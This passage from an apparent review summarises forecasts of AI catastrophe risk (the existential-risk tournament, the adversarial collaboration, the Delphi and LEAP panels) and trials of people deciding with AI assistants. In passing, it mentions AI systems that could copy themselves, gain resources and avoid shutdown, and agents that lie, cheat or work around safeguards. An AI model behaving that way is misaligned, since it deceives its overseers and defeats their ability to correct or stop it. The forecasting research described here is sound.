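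The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The scores are therefore a poor reason to prefer the lower estimates.

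### The first forecasts to resolve

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to what happened.

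| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

How strongly these four outcomes favour the experts depends on whether they are independent. If they were, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the full set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as a single surprise, the experts' advantage is a factor of between two and four.

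Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but did not beat a simple rule of predicting either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which fits the earlier evidence for aggregation.

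People's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk. The AI results are still relevant to the risk. Someone who gave a low estimate because they expected slow progress now has a reason to raise it. But an AI's result in a mathematics competition is little reason for someone to change their estimate if they thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard even for a very capable AI.

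### Sceptics and worried experts work together

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had not had time to absorb the arguments, or had not met people who could present them well. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics had put the risk of extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others with knowledge of the field, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project.

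Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On the calls, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for the source of the disagreement.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

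| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released shortly before, and only one mentioned an argument about past extinctions. The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news but didn't take part, so the discussion may have contributed little to even this small convergence.

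The groups did seem to understand each other. At the end, each could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. But the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out one that the concerned group had included, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also noticed this omission. The sceptics' own case began from the reverse claim, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, so each side was asking the other to defend a long chain of steps.

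This result seems to conflict with Field's finding that experts disagree partly because some have heard fewer of the arguments about AI safety, but both can be true. Explaining the arguments may change the minds of people who have never heard them, while the sceptics here had already spent months on the subject in the tournament. The researchers also chose these sceptics because they still disagreed, so they were unusually hard to persuade.

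In other fields, scientists who collaborate with their opponents do not often abandon their views either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030, so that forecasters could check them long before 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 of these into quick forecasting questions and studied four in more depth.

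For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the third number they needed, the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen, from this rule:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

Suppose a concerned person puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers will make some advance in AI safety. If the advance would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, its absence must raise it to 29.7%. At least half the participants in each group had a crux question roughly as informative as this one. By the study's measure, such a question is 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

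One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while years of negative findings would reassure the concerned group. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

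Large reductions in disagreement are hard to achieve for a mathematical reason. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and they agree that some event has a 20% chance of happening. They will move to 45% and 3% if it happens, and to 20% and 0.5% if it doesn't. The gap between them, now 24 points, has a 20% chance of becoming 42 points and an 80% chance of becoming 19.5, which still averages 24. Learning whether an event happens can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is, or if the result could leave the sceptic more worried than the concerned person.

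The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much they can expect to raise them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1%. This limit applies only to what people expect in advance, so a surprise could still change their estimates a lot. Several events together could too, but the study did not ask about combinations.

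The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies or AI systems that tried to gain power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which feature in many public arguments about AI, mattered little to either group. One of the more informative questions for both was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think people would mostly take this as a sign of important new evidence, but it may also mean that some were following their peers.

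### What the groups still disagreed about

The groups were much closer on some long-run questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and also counted large falls in population or well-being as bad outcomes, the concerned group's median probability of a bad outcome was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we cannot tell how much each contributed.

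Timing mattered, however. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the idea that when a more intelligent species arrives, it has often wiped out less intelligent ones, one of the reference classes Freitas-Groff considered. The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond to danger.

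These disagreements stemmed from different attitudes to theory. The concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference may have little to do with temperament, because sceptics can point out that the predicted outcome has no precedent, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will occur. Another reader replied that this does not make long arguments any more reliable, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against it. That is a fair point about the particular argument, but the superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions where assuming slow change works well.

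### Two larger panels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments continued as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. Assuming practical safety measures were taken, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

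These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, but the study defined catastrophe much more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy. A million people are about 0.01% of humanity, whereas the tournament's threshold was 10%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

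*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make monthly forecasts, mostly about measurable things such as AI's share of US electricity use. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 1% probability by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

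The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Superforecasters therefore seem to doubt that harm will grow to an enormous scale, rather than simply being less worried about AI than experts are.

### Why the figures differ so much

The table below brings together some of the results. All are medians except the Delphi figure, which is a mean.

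| Exercise and group | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament, AI experts | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Collaboration, concerned group | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 20% |
| Collaboration, sceptics | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Delphi study, experts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
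| LEAP, experts | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2050 | 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid) |
| LEAP, experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

The same people can give very different estimates depending on how a catastrophe is defined. The sceptics in the collaboration gave a median of about 0.1% for an existential catastrophe but 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity. A threshold that counts financial losses can also be easier to reach than it sounds. Even if AI progress is slow, the median LEAP expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. AI causes only part of these losses, but an expert in the Delphi study who added up several years of AI-assisted fraud could count the total as a "catastrophe" even if nobody died.

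Definitions do not explain all of the difference, however. If an event of the smaller kind happens at all, LEAP's experts see about a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, this implies a probability of roughly 16% by then. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to an outcome that requires 20,000 times as many deaths. Its estimate also covered just one of 24 risks and a deadline one year earlier. But the panel's definition included intangible harm, which may account for some of the difference.

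Another cause is that Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high answers can pull well above what the typical person thinks. At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' mean was 0.54%, more than five times their median of 0.10%.

The choice of experts also matters. Most of the gap in the collaboration existed because the researchers recruited people with opposing views. The tournament's AI experts gave a median 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2100. Four years later, LEAP's experts answered a nearly identical question with medians of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates were lower even though AI had advanced faster than most people expected in the meantime. LEAP's organisers may have recruited a less worried group, or experts in general may have become less worried, but the medians don't distinguish between these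 explanations.

Finally, the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In one comparison, members of the public gave a median probability of existential risk of 5% with one version of a question and 1 in 15 million with another. The versions differed in their example probabilities and in whether people had to answer in percentages or odds. Experts are probably less suggestible, but the tournament showed its participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

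Researchers can also misread their own questions. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that one question about scenarios of AI progress asked forecasters to predict how other people would later judge that progress, rather than how likely each scenario was. The institute revised its report.

### Which disagreements could a reasoning tool reach?

AI assistants can help most easily when experts are missing facts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030.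 The institute and the research group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. An assistant that tracked such tests could have told the experts that their own forecasts gave them reason to consider a figure five times as high.

But the superforecasters in that survey had given answers similar to the experts', so the correction would have moved both groups in the same direction. It might have made everyone more accurate without reducing their disagreement.

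A tool could also bring out unstated assumptions by asking each person what they count as a catastrophe, when they expect AI to surpass humans and whether they think a few survivors would be enough for humanity to recover. The moderators of the adversarial collaboration did this themselves, over about 35 hours of calls. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models for similar work in another field: organising information, structuring a debate and suggesting experiments that might settle it.

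Software can easily find inconsistent estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, thinks a dangerous capability has a 50% chance of appearing, and would raise their risk estimate to 5% if it did. The last two numbers imply a risk of at least 2.5%, so at least one of the three must be wrong, though the person still has to decide which one to change.

In the Delphi results, 18 risks had a probability of at least 10%. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. If the same few events would cause all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%. The categories overlap, since an AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. A tool could prompt each expert for an overall probability and show how it compares with the separate ones.

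Starting assumptions are much harder to change. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies people's odds by the same factor wherever they start, provided they agree on how strong it is. For example, a sceptic might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person might put it at 25%. If both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't, the sceptic moves to 1% and the concerned person to 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. If the evidence were 100,000 times as likely, both would end up at 99% or higher.

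Cotra (2026) describes the purpose of science in a similar way in *Science and speculation*. Cotra, who is very concerned about AI risk, argues that people will never agree on subtle questions about starting probabilities. Scientific institutions get round this by collecting evidence strong enough to overwhelm the differences. To do so, they exclude a lot of weaker evidence that an ideal reasoner would use, much as courts exclude rumours. This delays agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but scientists took about another eighty years to reach a consensus.

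Cotra therefore has some sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, but strongly disagrees with them about the risk itself. If governments relaxed their standards of evidence, Cotra expects that vaccine bans would be a more likely result than sensible AI regulation. But Cotra also thinks there is a serious chance that these cautious standards will "get us killed", because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it.

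When the sceptics and the concerned group argued over theory, they disagreed about how much weight a long argument deserves. A tool cannot settle this just by setting out the argument more clearly, since the sceptics could already summarise the arguments that failed to persuade them. It might help by collecting past predictions that relied on similar chains of reasoning and checking how often they came true. The institute has proposed studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better forecasts. The result would give both sides some evidence about a standard they now mostly take for granted, although they might disagree about which past arguments were similar enough to count.

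Cotra is hopeful that researchers can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time. Ten or fifteen years ago, people could only speculate about whether anyone would let AI agents run unsupervised on the internet. Now there are thousands of public examples of agents that lie, cheat or work around safeguards to finish a task. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said that demonstrations of harmful behaviour would change their minds, so such evidence is more likely to persuade them than further debate. But Rosenberg and colleagues warn that when someone reports an AI system resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may assume it only technically met the definition.

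## Do people judge better with an AI assistant?

Researchers can test an AI assistant without waiting for experts on AI risk to agree. They give the assistant to some people and not to others, then score both groups on questions with known answers. In most of these trials, people with an assistant do better than people without one. In the trials that also tested the AI alone, it usually did better than the people using it.

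### Six questions and a biased assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran the first large trial of language-model assistants in forecasting. In November 2023, they asked 991 people recruited online to estimate six quantities for the end of the year, such as the price of a dollar in roubles and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Every participant had to use a chat window at least once.

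One group's assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, much weaker model that was told not to make forecasts. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the true value and rescaled these errors to average them across questions.

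| Group | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model, no forecasts (control) | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Biased assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the good assistant reduced error by 24% (d ≈ 0.35) and the biased one by 28% (d ≈ 0.5). These effects are about as large as those of an hour's training in the Good Judgment Project.

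The biased assistant helped a surprising amount, given that its own forecasts were worse on every question. Its forecast for sea arrivals was almost six times the true figure, while the good assistant's was only 20% too high. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. Many people may also have had no idea of the rough size of these quantities. The biased assistant's figure for a US stock index was 13% too high, but still much better than a guess by someone who has never heard of the index.

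The result also depends heavily on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people seem to have entered something like the price of a bitcoin instead, which was far too low. The biased assistant's users gave much higher numbers, which were closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers chose to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so the trial isn't conclusive about how much the quality of the advice matters.

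The 24% improvement is relative to people who used a weak chatbot that refused to forecast, not people who worked without AI. Schoenegger and colleagues gave every group a chatbot so that all the groups would put similar effort into the task. But the weak chatbot could have distracted or misled people, in which case the benefit of a good assistant over no assistant would be smaller than 24%. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out from their data that using a good assistant led to less accurate forecasts than working without AI, though they think this unlikely.

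### Doctors with difficult cases

Most of the newer trials with experts come from medicine, where researchers can use cases whose diagnosis is known. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Clinicians without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

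The clinicians did worse than GPT-5 mainly because they often rejected its advice when it was right. They wrote down their own diagnoses before seeing its suggestions. In 178 cases they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, and they corrected themselves in only 85 of these. A wrong suggestion led them to abandon just one of their 69 correct first diagnoses. They may be worse at resisting bad advice than this suggests, because the 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with them.

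The control group could not consult other resources, so the benefit over ordinary practice may be smaller than 20 percentage points. Before receiving advice, the AI group answered correctly in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the control group. The AI group's participants may have tried less hard because they knew that help was coming. Comparing only their answers before and after the advice would have given a benefit of 32 points, so similar studies that rely on this comparison may overstate the benefit.

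*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports such a comparison, in which 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing advice from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The advice probably helped, but these gains may overstate its effect, both for the same reason and because the physicians had a second look at each case.

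Earlier trials gave mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases each. Those with a language model scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* used chat logs from two trials to test whether physicians got poor advice because they typed in only fragments of each case. Those who pasted in the whole case did not score higher than those who typed short queries.

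A more structured way of working did better in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), in which 70 US physicians worked with a customised GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the physician's and commented on the differences. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with ordinary reference tools. The AI alone scored 87% in the detailed results (the summary gives 90%), which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggest that the physician's answer sometimes influenced it, which can make an assistant seem to confirm a person's view when it is only repeating it.

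### Richer reports and worse forecasts

Intelligence analysts and risk experts seldom work on cases with one right answer. Financial analysts are a closer comparison, because they collect conflicting evidence, write reports and make forecasts that events later test. In December 2023, the data company FactSet gave its subscribers an AI assistant at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) treats this as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control give a tool to some people and not others. Using 46,853 analyses of individual companies by US analysts between January 2022 and October 2024, it compares how reports that cited FactSet changed with how other reports changed over the same period.

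After the AI arrived, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But on average, the relative accuracy of the analysts' forecasts fell. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads had little or no decline.

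Xue and colleagues think the analysts had more information than they could properly weigh. The FactSet reports contained more conflicting signals, and reports with conflicting signals tended to have less accurate forecasts. To check whether the information had become worse, the researchers trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the same signals. The model's accuracy did not fall for the FactSet reports, even where the analysts' accuracy did.

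This is good evidence about real professional work, though weaker than a randomised trial because the researchers knew which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts used its AI. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so the later reports came from a somewhat different mix of analysts. The researchers adjusted for differences between analysts, companies and brokers, and found no similar change in reports that cited rival data services. A reader who judged these reports by their breadth would have thought the analysis had improved. An assistant that gives an AI-risk expert a long table of evidence might cause the same problem.

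### Help with the structure of an analysis

People using a chat window have to work out what to ask. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, tested whether an assistant built around a professional method helps people more than a chat window does. They asked 800 people recruited online to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation using 15 documents. The method required them to identify where the parties agreed, what interests lay behind each side's demands and what their own organisation could not concede.

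One group had only the documents and a notepad, and a second also had a chatbot. A third received an AI analysis that had already applied the method, while a fourth built the same kind of analysis by talking to the AI. Everyone then answered written questions without the AI or the documents, but kept their notes and chat transcripts. Taken together, the three AI groups covered more of what experienced negotiators look for than the group without AI, and the two groups with a structured analysis covered more than the chatbot group.

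Participants improved only on matters that the method brought to their attention. They did not cover the risks in a proposed deal any better. Even with the structured tools, they seldom asked the AI to check or challenge the analysis. Software built around ACH could have the same weakness, by helping analysts fill in the matrix without prompting them to ask which hypothesis is missing. The participants were not professional negotiators, and the scores measured how thoroughly they prepared, not whether they would have reached a better agreement.

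*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI assistant with training in reasoning. The researchers assigned 1,053 first-year economics and management students, class by class, to one of four groups, which received a short training game in causal reasoning, ChatGPT (GPT-4o), both or neither. The game taught students to explain why one thing leads to another and to state what would show that they were wrong. Everyone then had 45 minutes to recommend how a university could make alumni more aware of its merchandise and sell them more of it. Master's students graded the recommendations from 1 to 5.

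| Outcome | Effect of training | Effect of ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains why the recommendation would work | Better by about 0.55 standard deviations | No clear effect |
| States what would show it to be wrong | Better by about 0.85 standard deviations | No clear effect |
| Logical coherence | Better by about 0.15 standard deviations | Better by about 0.45 standard deviations |
| Grade, from 1 to 5 (control group 2.09) | None, or slightly negative | Up by 0.86 |

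The training changed how students reasoned but did not improve their grades, much as ACH changed the British analysts' work without making their conclusions more accurate. Here, though, the grades may be a poor measure of quality. Recommendations that explained their mechanism or said what would disprove them received lower grades, other things being equal, and graders favoured conventional answers. ChatGPT made the recommendations more like those of three people with relevant expertise. About half of its effect on grades remained after the researchers controlled for the number of ideas, the coherence of the argument and features of the text, so it seems to have improved the content as well as the writing.

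Nobody tested whether the recommendations would have sold more merchandise. There were only 13 classes, so chance differences between them could matter more than the number of students suggests. Several authors worked for OpenAI. For contested risks, the students' habit of stating what would prove them wrong may be more valuable than the grades implied, because that is how people find the points their disagreement depends on. Students who had both the training and ChatGPT still stated what would prove them wrong.

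### Showing people the AI's reasoning

Many AI assistants now show some of their reasoning, which might help people notice mistakes. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems of the kind used in US law-school admissions. Everyone had an AI assistant, and the researchers chose problems on which it averaged five correct answers out of ten. One group saw just the assistant's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw its full reasoning before deciding whether to click for the answer.

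People who saw summaries were no more accurate than those who saw only answers, but they trusted the assistant more. People who saw the full reasoning were less accurate. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done, the full-reasoning group most of all. The researchers suspect that people who enjoy using an assistant mistake their enjoyment for understanding the problem.

The result for summaries is more reliable than the result for full reasoning, because the summary and answer-only groups both used GPT-5. The full-reasoning group used a smaller model because GPT-5's full reasoning is not available. Participants in that group also had to take an extra step to see the answer. The researchers had selected problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the smaller model's reasoning may have been harder to follow.

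Explanations are sometimes useful. In the radiology trial in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians with AI advice outperformed those without it, and the format of the advice had a large effect. Physicians given a standard answer scored 5 percentage points higher than the control group, and those given a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher, but neither of these gains was statistically significant. An explanation's effect on accuracy therefore has to be tested, because users may like an explanation that doesn't improve their judgement.

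### When a pair beats its better member

A person and an AI show complementarity if they do better together than the better of the two does alone. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and the person using the AI is right 70% of the time. The AI has helped the person, but anyone who only wanted the right answer would do better to use the AI alone. Researchers can detect this only if their trial includes an AI-only group.

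The main evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. They use Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. The first, by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how much this depended on whether the person or the AI was more skilled. The pair did better than either alone when the person was more skilled (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was (g = −0.54).

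According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), human-AI pairs tended to lose on decision-making tasks and gain on creative ones. The loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some hope that newer AI would work better with people.

The evidence so far does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Pairs did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, though those studies may have differed from the others in other ways too.

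Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis come from experiments that tested the AI alone, so the less favourable figure is based on much less evidence. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison is also slightly unfair to pairs. The researchers compare each pair with whichever of the person and the AI scored higher alone, and one will usually score higher by luck even if they are equally good. With 30 people or answers in each group, this would make the pair look about 0.1 standard deviations worse than it is. That could explain part of the loss but not most of it.

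### Too little trust and too much

A person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone when they reject its good advice, and worse than they would alone when they accept its bad advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured both mistakes in ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether people would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched only 34% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted their first answer, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them.

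The researchers propose that the person and the AI instead answer separately. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This method beat ordinary advice in all ten sets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. In 100 typical cases, the person and the AI disagree in about 34, and the AI is right in 21 of those. The table explains the gain by showing how many of the 34 each approach would get right, based on the averages that Berger and colleagues report.

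| Who decides when the person and the AI disagree | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first person, ignoring the AI | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| The AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The second person did much better than someone who had already committed to an answer. But on these averages, simply following the AI would have done equally well without a second person. This is partly because the second person agreed with the AI's wrong answers slightly more often than not, as the second column of numbers shows. Such correlated error, in which several judges tend to make the same mistake on the same question, limits how much a human check can add.

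People in these studies mostly trusted the AI too little. Other experiments have found over-reliance, where people accept an assistant's answer when their own judgement or a check would have done better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions, and made the first ten correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which people were less accurate with wrong advice than with none.

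Some of the difference may come from when people saw the AI's advice. The kidney specialists who resisted GPT-5's advice had already written down their own diagnoses. The radiologists saw the suggestion while they were still forming a view, after seeing ten examples in which the system was right. Committing to an answer first probably protects people from bad advice but also makes them reluctant to accept good advice. Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was very accurate, and physicians who saw its opinion first scored 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who committed first.

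### Weighting answers by confidence

A person can improve on a more accurate AI if the AI's confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the half of questions where it is confident and 50% of the half where it is unsure, which makes 70% overall. A person is right on 60% of each half. If the person uses the AI's answer when it is confident and their own when it is unsure, they will be right on 75% of questions (half of 90% plus half of 60%), which is better than either alone.

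A person can follow the AI when it sounds confident and use their own judgement when it does not. This improves on always following the AI only under two conditions. First, the AI must be right more often when it sounds confident. If it were right 70% of the time either way, the pair could do no better than to always follow it. Second, the person must do better than the AI on the questions where the AI is weak. If both are right half the time on those questions, relying on the person does not improve accuracy.

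*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested the first condition in an experiment that gave people AI assistants that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Each assistant's score was the chance that it would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means its confidence doesn't help tell them apart. The higher the assistant's score, the more often the person and assistant together were more accurate than either alone. The estimated trend implies that raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 would improve the pair's accuracy, relative to that of its better member, by about 5 percentage points.

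When both members report their confidence, software can combine their answers. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, use a formula that, for a choice between A and B, amounts to

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Here x₁ is the person's confidence and x₂ the AI's, counted as positive for A and negative for B. The weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how reliable each has been on past questions. (The full formula also has a constant, which corrects for a general tendency towards A or B.)

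For example, a person might choose A with a confidence of 80 out of 100, while an AI chooses B with a confidence of 30. The AI has been more reliable, so its weight is 0.04 and the person's is 0.02. The sum is 0.02 × 80 − 0.04 × 30 = 0.4, which gives A a probability of about 60%. The result favours the person's answer because the AI is unsure. If the AI's confidence were 60, the sum would be −0.8, and the probability of A would fall to 31%.

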